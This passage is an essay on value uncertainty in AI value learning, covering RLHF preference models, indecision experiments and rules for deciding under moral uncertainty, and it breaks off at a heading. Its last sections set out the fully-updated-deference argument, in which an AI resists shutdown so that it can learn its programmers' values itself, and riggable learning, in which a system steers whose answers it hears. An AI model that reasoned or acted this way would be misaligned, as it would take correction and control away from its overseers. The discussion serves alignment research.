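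In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the expectation that values would converge. They call it the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They would assume that disagreement is permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. For example, cultures disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, help for those in need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. They cite research suggesting that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think.

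That evidence gives us reason to doubt that schooling alone will make people agree, but no study has observed people after the kind of reflection that CEV describes. CEV also doesn't depend on complete agreement. Leibo and colleagues raise a better objection when they question why idealized people's wishes should take precedence over the wishes people have now. If Ines and her neighbour would agree only after becoming people they can't recognise, both might prefer a compromise they can understand today.

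### When small differences matter

Yudkowsky fears that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would produce a future that people consider worthless. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of a powerful human. The reasoning is not specific to AI. Two agents with different values may want similar things in everyday life, but if one could rearrange galaxies to suit its values perfectly, the result might contain almost nothing that the other considers good.

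One reply is that reflection would lead all humans to converge. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", as quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the essay headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. He points out that many human values are selfish or favour particular people. Ines's neighbour and a fisherman in another country may both care most about their own children. They have the same kind of value, but they want different things when there isn't enough for both families.

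One commenter objected that, if this argument were right, every new person with different values would be bad for everyone else. Yet it seems doubtful that we would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each of us would have a larger share of the power. More people can mean more trade and faster innovation, so everyone may get more of what they want. Another commenter replied that this is true of ordinary life, where people's interests overlap and most people care about one another to some degree, but Carlsmith worries about what would happen if one person could remake the universe.

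The reply seems right, and it limits the worry. In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that small flaws in an AI's values are mainly a problem if it pursues long-term goals with extreme force, and that people don't need to build such systems. Similarly, Ines and her neighbour need to agree much more closely to decide what the whole future should contain than to decide how to fish next year.

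### Compromise without convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted without changing its values. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Partly because of the arguments in this essay, he now says 5 to 10%.

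Similar views don't always make a bargain easier. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. People could also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless people who do care gave him what he wanted. Forethought's essay concludes that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

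Ines's brothers might agree to kill every fish quickly if she stopped criticising them and helped to sell the catch. This bargain could suit Ines and her brothers, but it would not show whether eating fish is right. It would also protect the fish only as far as Ines cared about them and had something to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly point out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups demanded it, which chickens will never do.

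## Can a value-learning system tell the three kinds apart?

Bargaining works only if each side knows roughly what the other wants, and CEV would start from a detailed model of every person's mind. Existing value learning systems have much less information. Many learn from records of which of two options someone preferred, and these records don't include the reason for the choice.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, companies use people's choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, warns that the choices are not ground truth. People make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree.

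### Three people with the same score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the formula for noisily rational choice with two options and a β of 1. If A's score is higher by 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, she chooses it 88% of the time. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For someone who chooses A with frequency p, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.1 if she chooses A three-quarters of the time and zero if she chooses it half the time.

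Suppose a canteen serves a fish dish and a vegetable stew every day, and three customers each choose the fish on 10 days out of 20. Omar likes both dishes equally and sees no moral question in the choice. Lena objects to suffering but doesn't know whether fish feel pain, so she chooses based on whatever she last read about it. Ines knows that fish feel pain and is torn between their suffering and her family's way of life.

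For all three, the difference in scores is zero. Another thousand days of the same behaviour would only make the estimate more precise. The scores don't show how much is at stake either, because adding 100 to both would leave every prediction unchanged. The model represents Omar and Ines identically, even though Omar cares little which dish he gets and Ines cares a great deal.

Sotala's remaining kind of uncertainty can produce the same record. Noor sometimes feels disgust at the fish counter and doesn't know whether she is reacting to the animals' suffering or to the mess. She takes the stew when the disgust is strong, which is about half the time.

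A group can also produce a difference of zero if half its members always choose fish and the other half always choose stew. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two options can't reveal what types of people a mixed group contains. To find out, researchers need people to rank at least three options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects choices but is missing from the data, which would include Lena's reading. It proves that standard training combines the contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. With two options, this favours the one people choose more often.

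### Letting people say they can't decide

An obvious improvement is to add a third answer, "no preference". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely include this answer because it seems to convey no useful information about the two options.

An older experiment suggests that it does convey something. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, using 15 pairs of patients. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also say they would flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers.

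Among people who could flip a coin, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patients 77% of the vote, and ignoring the flips gives 89%. Neither matches the 83% in the group that had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, rather than the 50% we would expect if flipping meant having no preference.

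McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. So a record of forced choices can show a strong preference where most people would rather not choose.

The researchers then tested whether people might be undecided because the options are too similar, because both are good or both are bad, or because the options conflict, with each better in a different respect. They fitted a model of each explanation to 20 answers from each of 106 people who had sometimes flipped a coin. No model was best for everyone. The similarity model fitted 27% of people best, and the conflict model fitted nobody best.

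Even so, some people may have been torn. The conflict model was crude because it assumed that people are undecided unless one patient is better in every respect by some margin. Also, 20 answers is very little data. The researchers also cite Chang's idea of parity to support the similarity model, but options on a par can be very different.

### Four tests

A system can't tell Omar, Lena, Ines and Noor apart just by watching them choose. The table shows the results we might expect from four simple tests.

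| | Omar, indifferent | Lena, missing a fact | Ines, torn | Noor, unsure what she is reacting to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a free coffee to the fish | Nearly always takes fish | Still split | Still split | Still split |
| Explain that fish feel pain | No change | Takes the stew | Already knows | May not change |
| Repeat the choice | Varies for no important reason | Varies with what she last read | Varies with whom she last saw | Varies with how the fish looks |
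| Ask for reasons | "I don't mind" | Names something she wants to find out | Names two values | Can't say, or guesses |

The coffee test is a version of the small-improvement argument. The coffee should settle the matter for Omar, but it is trivial compared with what worries the others. The test therefore distinguishes Omar's tie from the other cases, but not Lena's ignorance from Ines's conflict.

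The result would mislead us if Ines disliked coffee, so we should first check that each person prefers fish with coffee to fish without it. The improvement also has to be small, because a large enough improvement would persuade someone who was torn. And we have to look for a big jump like Omar's. If the coffee raised the score of the fish by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that someone who had been evenly split would now choose the fish 55% of the time. We would need almost 800 choices to have a good chance of noticing that change.

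In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a related test on language models. They took statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, each better than the last in one respect. They then asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes. They repeated each comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the trials. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

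The researchers kept only the 100 sets, out of 146, in which another language model agreed that each version was better than the last. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of comparisons, or 59% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated how coherent language models' values are.

However, someone like Ines would probably fail this test too. If she chose at random between fish and stew while the fish got slightly better, she would sometimes pick the fish less often by chance, and a single dip counts as a failure. The researchers also measure the overall trend, which is a less strict test. Still, a low score could come from incoherent values or from a conflict that small improvements don't settle.

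Explaining that fish feel pain should help Lena most. If she then takes the stew every day, she was split because she lacked that fact. But if someone remains split, we may just have supplied the wrong fact. A distressing video might also make Ines give up fish without teaching her anything new, and we would wrongly conclude that she had been missing information. We could check by having different people present the same fact in different ways. If only the video worked, its emotional effect would be the more likely explanation.

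An easier version is to ask people what they would choose if fish felt pain, and what they would choose if fish didn't. Lena would give two different answers and Omar would say both times that he didn't mind, but they would only be predicting their choices.

### What repeated answers reveal

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another had rated a neutral reply to whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers suggest that this person saw the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

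One dataset contained 44 cases in which someone's ratings of exactly the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 57% were classed as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. Another 9% seemed to come from confusion about the task, and only one case seemed to involve a genuine view that was still unsettled.

These percentages depend on judgement, because the researchers classified each case partly by its content. They reasonably assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, but they could not have inferred this from the ratings alone. They also have no separate category for someone with two stable values that conflict. Ines would probably count as constructing her preference each day, and Lena might too.

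A person who always gives the same answer can still be mistaken. Vera, who thinks five-sided fruit is poisonous, would vote to ban it every time. Asking the same question repeatedly also fails to detect people who understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Their ratings will disagree even if each person is perfectly consistent.

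### Asking people why

Reasons seem to be the most direct evidence, since Lena can say she is wondering about pain and Ines can say she is thinking of her brothers. Even a few ready-made answers might help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) offered several versions of the undecided answer, including "Both patients are too similar", "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The similarity answer would suit someone like Omar, and the request for information would suit Lena. Ines might choose "Both patients deserve the kidney", but so could someone who found two excellent options equally good.

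Dickerson and colleagues gave these options to language models, though, not people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely chose any of them. The researchers also trained four smaller models on choices made by 132 people who had been allowed to flip a coin. The trained models did express indecision, but they were poor at predicting when a person would be undecided. In more than 60% of the cases where they expressed indecision, the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person was undecided.

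The reasons people give can also mislead us, because people may invent them afterwards or mistake one kind of doubt for another. Noor might say she cares about suffering because that sounds better than admitting she dislikes mess. Her reactions to clean and messy fish would be better evidence.

The tests work better together. If neither the coffee nor any fact we can think of settles Ines's choice, and she keeps naming the same two values, then she is probably torn between them, though this verdict is provisional.

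### Averaging a conflict away

Suppose the canteen decides to serve only one dish and lets a machine pick the one with the higher score. Fish and stew have equal scores, but fish costs a cent less per portion, so if the machine takes any account of cost, it will serve fish every day. Omar loses nothing. But for Ines, the machine has used a one-cent difference to permanently settle a conflict she could not settle herself, and she will never get the stew she used to choose half the time.

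Removing inconsistent people from the data can have a similar effect. In the second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

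So inconsistency is not just random error that cancels out in a large sample. Some of the link may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But the result doesn't show which verdicts were better. If some of the inconsistent people were torn about borderline requests, leaving them out would remove people who could see both sides.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a more elaborate model of noise could handle all this, for example by giving each person her own level of reliability. They accept that such a model might fit the data but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. An answer that depends on the wording still contains some information about values, while a random answer contains none. Their argument applies at least as well to Ines. A low reliability score would mark her as a poor source of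 information about her own values, when she may be reporting them accurately.

### Turning ignorance into a value

Suppose Vera votes against five-sided fruit 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives a ban a score about 2.9 higher than allowing the fruit, and more votes would only make this estimate more certain. If the system later learns that the fruit is harmless, it has no basis for changing the score, because her votes don't show why she rejects the fruit.

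The system might then keep enforcing the ban long after everyone knew it was pointless. It would also have no reason to tell Vera the truth, because it estimates that she already has what she wants. This error is harder to notice than the others, since a confident mistake and a settled value produce the same consistent record.

### Finding an answer or producing one

A system can also make the opposite mistake and look for a hidden fact where there is only a conflict. Suppose it assumes that Ines must care more about either animals or her family. It expects her to choose stew 75% of the time if she cares more about animals, and fish 75% of the time if she cares more about family. It starts from even odds, repeatedly asks her to choose, and updates by Bayes' rule until it is 99% sure of one answer.

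Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by three, so the system stops when one dish is five answers ahead. If Ines is really split and answers at random, this takes 25 questions on average. The system is then more than 99% confident that she prefers one dish, although it was equally likely to settle on the other.

Questions can also be used to influence people, though nobody in this example is trying to influence Ines. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that used training or different question wording to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model of preference. This may be useful when people have a clear goal but misunderstand the task, but when they are torn, there may be no better answer to bring out.

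Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied what happens when a system acts on a reward function that it is still learning. In their main example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the career that parent recommends. Success is easier to achieve in banking, so a banking career is worth 10 by a banker's standards, while a medical career is worth only 1 by a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the best way to get a high score is to ask the mother, which means the child is choosing what to value while appearing to learn it.

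Learning is uninfluenceable, in their terms, if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world and the system's observations are just evidence about those facts:

P(reward function, given what has happened) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward function, given that world) × P(that world, given what has happened)

The system's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not what the right answer is. If the parents were certain to agree and the child didn't know which career they favoured, asking either parent would reveal the same fact, so the child's learning would be uninfluenceable.

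Otherwise the learning is influenceable. The most serious kind is "riggable" learning, where the system can push the expected result towards a reward function that suits it. In a milder case, each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, so the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". But when the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which of them the child asks.

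Armstrong and colleagues simulated the example with a learning program that moved around a small grid and lost 0.1 points for each step. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the program could predict her answer but still went to get it before collecting the banker's reward, because only her actual answer counted. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the reward would have earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the program avoided getting an answer from either of them. Without an answer, the question officially remained open, so the program could collect the banker's reward and count half of it.

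Uninfluenceable learning is possible in principle for Lena, because her choice depends on a fact about fish. Ines's answer may depend on whether she last spoke to her cousin, who is against eating fish, or her uncle, who is for it. If a system counts her next answer as her true values, and pleasing her brothers is easier than protecting fish, the system has an incentive to send her uncle to talk to her before she answers.

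Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. The system should use the answer a person would have given if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as never being switched on. The system then gains nothing by influencing her, because her actual answer matters only as evidence of what she would have said.

This would remove the incentive to send the uncle. But Ines's answer would then depend on which relative she would have met anyway, which is no better a guide to what she values. The remedy could also work against Lena. If the system stays silent by default, the answer that counts is the one she would have given without learning that fish feel pain. We could choose a default in which the system tells her the relevant facts, but then someone has to decide which facts those are and how to present them.

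The paper also acknowledges that uninfluenceable learning requires people to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

### Three accounts of vagueness

Dobbe and colleagues also think that developers are too quick to treat open questions about values as missing information. They distinguish normative uncertainty, which concerns features of the world that a system could learn, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet agreed on any standard for the system to learn.

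An earlier version of their paper uses Amazon's face recognition software to illustrate the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union used the software to compare photos of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photos and got false matches, 40% of which were for people of colour. Amazon replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such purposes. Further tests could measure the error rate at every threshold, but they would not show whether the software is safe if the police can choose any threshold they like.

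Dobbe and colleagues trace such disputes to vagueness, traditionally illustrated by a heap of sand from which someone removes one grain at a time. They match each of three philosophical accounts of vagueness to an approach to designing AI. The table also lists the closest match to each account among Sotala's kinds.

| Account | When does it stop being a heap? | What developers rely on | Closest of Sotala's kinds |
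|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At an exact number of grains, which we may not know | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour | Epistemic or descriptive |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Even complete knowledge of the universe would not settle it | People's right to refuse the system | Intrinsic |
| Semantic indeterminism | It depends on how a community uses the word | Checks that outcomes are fair to different groups | None |

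The parallel is closest for epistemicism. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every option has a definite score that more data will reveal, which makes sense for Lena once she has the facts. The parallel is also fairly close for ontic incomparabilism, since Ines could know everything about fish and her family without learning which matters more. But refusal is a way to reject a system, and Ines can't reject both of her values.

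Semantic indeterminism has no real equivalent in Sotala's list. Descriptive uncertainty is also about finding the right words, but Sotala assumes that a person already has settled values for those words to describe. According to semantic indeterminism, the boundary of a term like "heap" or "safe system" depends on how a community agrees to use it.

The two schemes also have different purposes. Epistemicism and its rivals are competing theories, so at most one of them can be right about a given boundary, whereas one person can have Sotala's kinds of uncertainty at the same time. Dobbe and colleagues are also concerned with groups, whose members have different interests and unequal power. If Ines committed to one of her values, that would not bind her neighbour.

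Their matches are also fairly loose. Mark Zuckerberg once said he would bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what we care about. The 2019 version of the paper uses this as an example of semantic indeterminism, and the 2021 version as an example of epistemicism. The later choice seems right, since such a law would be a fact that no one has discovered yet.

Still, semantic indeterminism raises a problem that Sotala's kinds don't cover. If some customers think "vegetarian" includes fish and others don't, the canteen could ask everyone whether they want a vegetarian menu and get an even split, although nobody is ignorant, torn or unsure of her own values. More data about their preferences would not explain the split, so the canteen would have to ask what they mean by the word.

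## What should a system do about each kind?

A system that has identified why people are unsure must still choose whether to ask them, act on its best guess, look for a compromise or leave the decision to them. Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty. These rules start with weights on different moral views, and most also use scores for how good each act is according to each view.

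Suppose Dana, who values both welfare and rights, runs a hospital. A research team urgently wants its patients' records, and she can't reach the patients to ask for consent. Sharing the records would help many sick people but violate the patients' privacy. Sharing scores +10 on the welfare view and −20 on the rights view, while refusing scores 0 on both. The welfare view has a weight of 0.6 and the rights view 0.4. For now, these weights are credences, so Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that the welfare view is true.

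### Three rules for choosing

The book *Moral Uncertainty* defends maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. Dana multiplies each view's score for an act by her credence in that view, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. For sharing the records, the total is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Refusing totals 0, so she should refuse. The rule treats moral doubt the way standard decision theory treats doubt about facts. A less probable view can decide the choice if the stakes under that view are high enough, which is why Jo should take the detour and spare the deer.

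A simpler rule is to follow one's favourite theory, meaning the one with the highest credence. Under this rule, Dana should share the records. The rule doesn't require comparing one view's scores with another's, but it also ignores the stakes, so she should share even if the rights view scored sharing at −2,000. The answer can also depend on how she counts views. She may realise that her 60% is split evenly between two welfare theories that disagree about animals but agree about medical records. The rights view is then her favourite at 40%, so she should refuse, although nothing relevant to the records has changed.

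The third rule is Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. Dana imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, so welfare has 60 seats and rights has 40. The welfare delegates would win a simple majority vote to share the records, but the delegates can also bargain. If the hospital must soon decide which ward to enlarge, and the rights delegates don't much mind which, they could offer their votes on the ward in return for keeping the records private. The parliament's answer depends on what else is on the agenda and on the rules for bargaining. Badly chosen rules can produce terrible bargains, as Cederborg's example of the threatened hell showed.

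### Do the scores share a scale?

The first rule works only if +10 on one view and −20 on the other are in the same units. Dana may be able to use a moral theory to judge that one violation of privacy is twice as bad as another, but not how bad either is compared with an illness. We could divide all of the rights view's scores by ten without changing its own comparisons. Sharing would then total 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, so under this rule Dana should share.

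Some theories provide even less information, and may only rank acts from best to worst or leave some pairs unranked. *Moral Uncertainty* therefore starts with what kind of comparison the theories allow, and uses a different rule from its default when the expected value isn't well defined.

On a common scale, a theory can also dominate Dana's decision even if she thinks it is very unlikely to be true. If she had a 1% credence in a theory on which sharing scored −10,000, that theory would contribute −100 to the total. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Limiting each theory's influence would avoid it, but would also prevent her from giving more weight to a theory on which an act really was catastrophic.

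### When is it worth asking?

So far, the weights have been credences in moral theories. They could instead measure any of the three kinds of uncertainty that Sotala described, and which kind they measure affects whether Dana should decide now or try to find out more.

Suppose she could learn for certain which view was true before she decided. There is a 60% chance that she would learn it was the welfare view and share the records, for a score of 10, and a 40% chance that she would learn it was the rights view and refuse, for a score of 0. Her average score would be 6. If she decides now, the best she can do is refuse, for a score of 0, so learning the truth first is worth 6 to her. She should postpone the decision if the delay would lower her score by less than 6.

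The same calculation applies if she is unsure which view describes her own values, or if an unknown fact would make her accept one view or the other. But if she knows that she values both welfare and privacy, and that welfare makes up 60% of what she cares about, there is no unknown answer to find. The good done by sharing and the violation of privacy would both count, and their total is −2.

| What the 0.6 and 0.4 measure | What could settle the question | Most it is worth to find out first |
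|---|---|---|
| The probability that each view describes Dana's values | Better self-knowledge | 6 |
| The probability that an unknown fact would lead her to each view | The fact | 6 |
| The probability that each view is the moral truth | Moral reasoning, if it can reveal the truth | 6 |
| How much she cares about each value | There is nothing to find out | 0 |

In every row, a system that has to act immediately should refuse. But a system that can ask Dana questions should do so in the first three cases and stop in the last. It might still help her by looking for a new option, such as sharing records with the names removed, which is a kind of value refinement.

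Sotala and MichaelA disagreed about how much these differences matter. MichaelA had begun a series of posts on decisions under moral uncertainty, and Sotala objected that a decision rule needs to specify which type of uncertainty it is for. He thought that when parts of someone's mind disagree about which values to endorse, the remedy is psychological and has little to do with decision theory.

MichaelA replied that he was asking how people should act while they are still uncertain, not how they can resolve their uncertainty. People can be unsure about tomorrow's weather because they have too little data, a bad model, or no time to finish a calculation, and the usual advice in each case is to maximise expected utility. He guessed that the source of moral uncertainty would similarly make little difference to the right decision rule. His later suggestion that Dana weight her values by their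 importance to her fits this view.

MichaelA is right about the choice between sharing and refusing today. But a system could also ask first, and it can't compare that option with the other two without knowing what the weights measure. He also noted that gathering more information may often be the best move under uncertainty.

His proposal also assumes that Dana has definite weights. Sharing the records is better than refusing if welfare makes up more than two-thirds of what she cares about, and worse if it makes up less. If that share shifts between 55% and 75% during a day, the rule gives different answers at different times. Someone as torn as Ines has not settled the trade-off the weights are supposed to express.

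This supports Sotala's view that intrinsic uncertainty needs different treatment, but it doesn't justify a machine using psychological methods on Dana. The machine could end her conflict by talking her into caring less about privacy, in which case she would share the records, but it could just as well end it by talking her into caring more. A system can offer to help her think, but it shouldn't measure its success by whether her conflict ends.

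### Agents that vote between theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) made an early attempt to turn such rules into working programs. They trained simple agents on trolley problems in a small grid world, using one reward function for utilitarianism and another for a deontological theory that counts only the harm the agent causes. They saw no clear way to put the theories on a common scale, so they adopted a principle of "proportional say", which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, regardless of the size of its scores.

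In their first method, Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and has a limited number of votes to cast for or against acts. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each act, and takes the act with the highest total. Of the designs discussed here, this is the closest to Bostrom's parliament.

When the agent faced only one decision, saving votes had no benefit. Both programs used all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs sometimes saved votes if the stakes of the first were low.

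Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the second-best act under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it, because the program for the more probable theory could always make its own first choice win.

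The second method, variance voting, subtracts each theory's average score from its scores, then divides the results by how widely the scores vary. This gives every theory the same overall spread. The programs can't vote tactically under this method. If we apply it to the table alone, the agent diverts the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

However, an option that neither theory recommends can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a way to cause a "doomsday", which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the other, and we measure the spread in that single case. The agent then diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% without the doomsday option, or above about 89% with it. The −300 makes the utilitarian scores vary so widely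 that, after rescaling, the difference between one death and five has little effect on the decision.

No voting method could avoid every such flaw. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that if a non-random method always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, one theory alone must determine the result. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore expected the best method to depend on the situation.

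A more serious limitation for Sotala's three kinds is that the designer sets the credences in advance, from personal judgement or a survey. The designer can change them later without retraining the agent, but nothing the agent observes will change them. So an agent with a 40% credence in the deontological theory behaves the same way whether that figure reflects ignorance or a conflict of values. Even in Dana's first three cases, it would never assign any value to asking.

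### Adjusting the weights to the situation

A later design changes the weights when the circumstances make a theory's verdict less reliable. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. A military blockade has made insulin scarce, so the stock may save many lives, but only if the blockade continues. The robot lacks the time and computing power to predict this well.

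The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological rule to rescue people in immediate danger. For the left-hand room, it multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, because the utilitarian prediction is unreliable there, and leaves its credence in the rule unchanged. It then rescales the two to add up to one, which gives about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule. The original credences still apply to the right-hand room, where both theories' verdicts are reliable.

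The adjustment doesn't change the decision in this example. Saving the insulin scores 1 on the utilitarian view and 0 on the deontological one, while rescuing the patient scores 0 and 3. Rescuing the patient has the higher total with or without the adjustment.

In a second example, the adjustment makes the robot choose the action that both theories rank lower. Both theories are now forms of utilitarianism, and both rank saving the insulin above rescuing the patient, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. With the original credences, saving the insulin has a total of 2.2 and rescuing the patient 1.2. After the adjustment, the total for rescuing the patient rises to 2.61, and the robot rescues the patient.

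Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses in the combined data. At Berkeley, women once had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because they more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot's decision is similarly acceptable.

The comparison explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on it. The robot doubts an ordinary fact, whether the blockade will continue. A utilitarian with the same doubt would give the insulin a lower expected value but would be no less of a utilitarian. If the robot adjusted the scores in this way and kept the same credences for both rooms, it could never choose an act that every theory ranked lower. Keeping doubts about facts separate from doubts about values is therefore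 safer.

In the same paper, the weights sometimes represent how many people hold a view and sometimes how confident one person is in it. A system needs a fair way to share influence between two groups with settled views that split 60–40, but it may need more information when one person's credences are split that way.

Szabo and Modgil also sketch a personal assistant that could help with this. Sally is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote and prefers Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously cared about value for money in hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that cost matters less this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns her reason as well as her choice, so it has some idea when to apply the same weights again.

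### A coin in a sealed box

A system that keeps asking people what they value because it is uncertain may also accept their corrections, but only while it expects to learn something.

LessWrong's *Moral Uncertainty* page describes an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he didn't. This agent has a reason to study the assassination, since it affects what cake is worth. The page then imagines an agent whose values depend on a quantum coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. If the coin landed heads, one utility function is correct, and if it landed tails, another is. The agent can never find out which, so it acts on their average:

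0.5 × utility if heads + 0.5 × utility if tails

From then on, it behaves exactly like an agent that was always certain of this averaged function. The page concludes that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

By this standard, intrinsic moral uncertainty doesn't function as uncertainty. If a system represented Ines's conflict as a 50% chance that only fish matter and a 50% chance that only her family does, it would look for the answer and, after failing to find one, permanently give each value half the weight. But Ines has not accepted that trade-off, and she may still commit to one of her values, whereas the sealed coin's result is already fixed.

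A system can also get stuck in this way when a person's values are definite. A machine that could only watch Petra would never learn whether she was a procrastinator or a panicker. It would act on a fixed average of the two, with weights from its designer.

### Why a system might stop deferring

Some researchers have hoped that moral uncertainty would make an AI corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or switch it off. It would do so because it would know that its picture of human values was incomplete and that people could tell when it was going wrong. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out an objection from Yudkowsky's side of the field.

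In its example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. It starts to act on the first, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI takes this as evidence that the first function is wrong and now gives each of the other two a 50% chance.

Suppose, using invented scores, that the AI would score 10 by acting on the right function and 0 by acting on the wrong one. Picking one of the two at random would score 5 on average, and a compromise between them would also score 5. If the AI lets the programmers switch it off, they will pursue what they actually value, which will score 7 whichever function is right. The AI therefore prefers to be switched off, even though people are less effective than it would be with the right goal.

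But the AI can also prevent the programmers from switching it off, study them until it knows which function is right, and then act on that function. This option is worth nearly 10. The programmers had an advantage only because they knew something the AI didn't, and once it can learn the same thing by watching them, it has no reason to defer. An AI that can foresee this already has a reason to resist being switched off.

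Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't keep the AI willing to let people take over. It was willing because it expected their actions to reflect the right function. If they do, it can learn the function from those actions. If their actions reveal nothing about the right function, the AI has no reason to think people will do better than it would, so it will average over its remaining uncertainty, as in the case of the sealed coin.

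This matters because the AI might end up with the wrong values, and its uncertainty might not cover the mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips. When people try to stop it, it asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips.

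### Russell's reply

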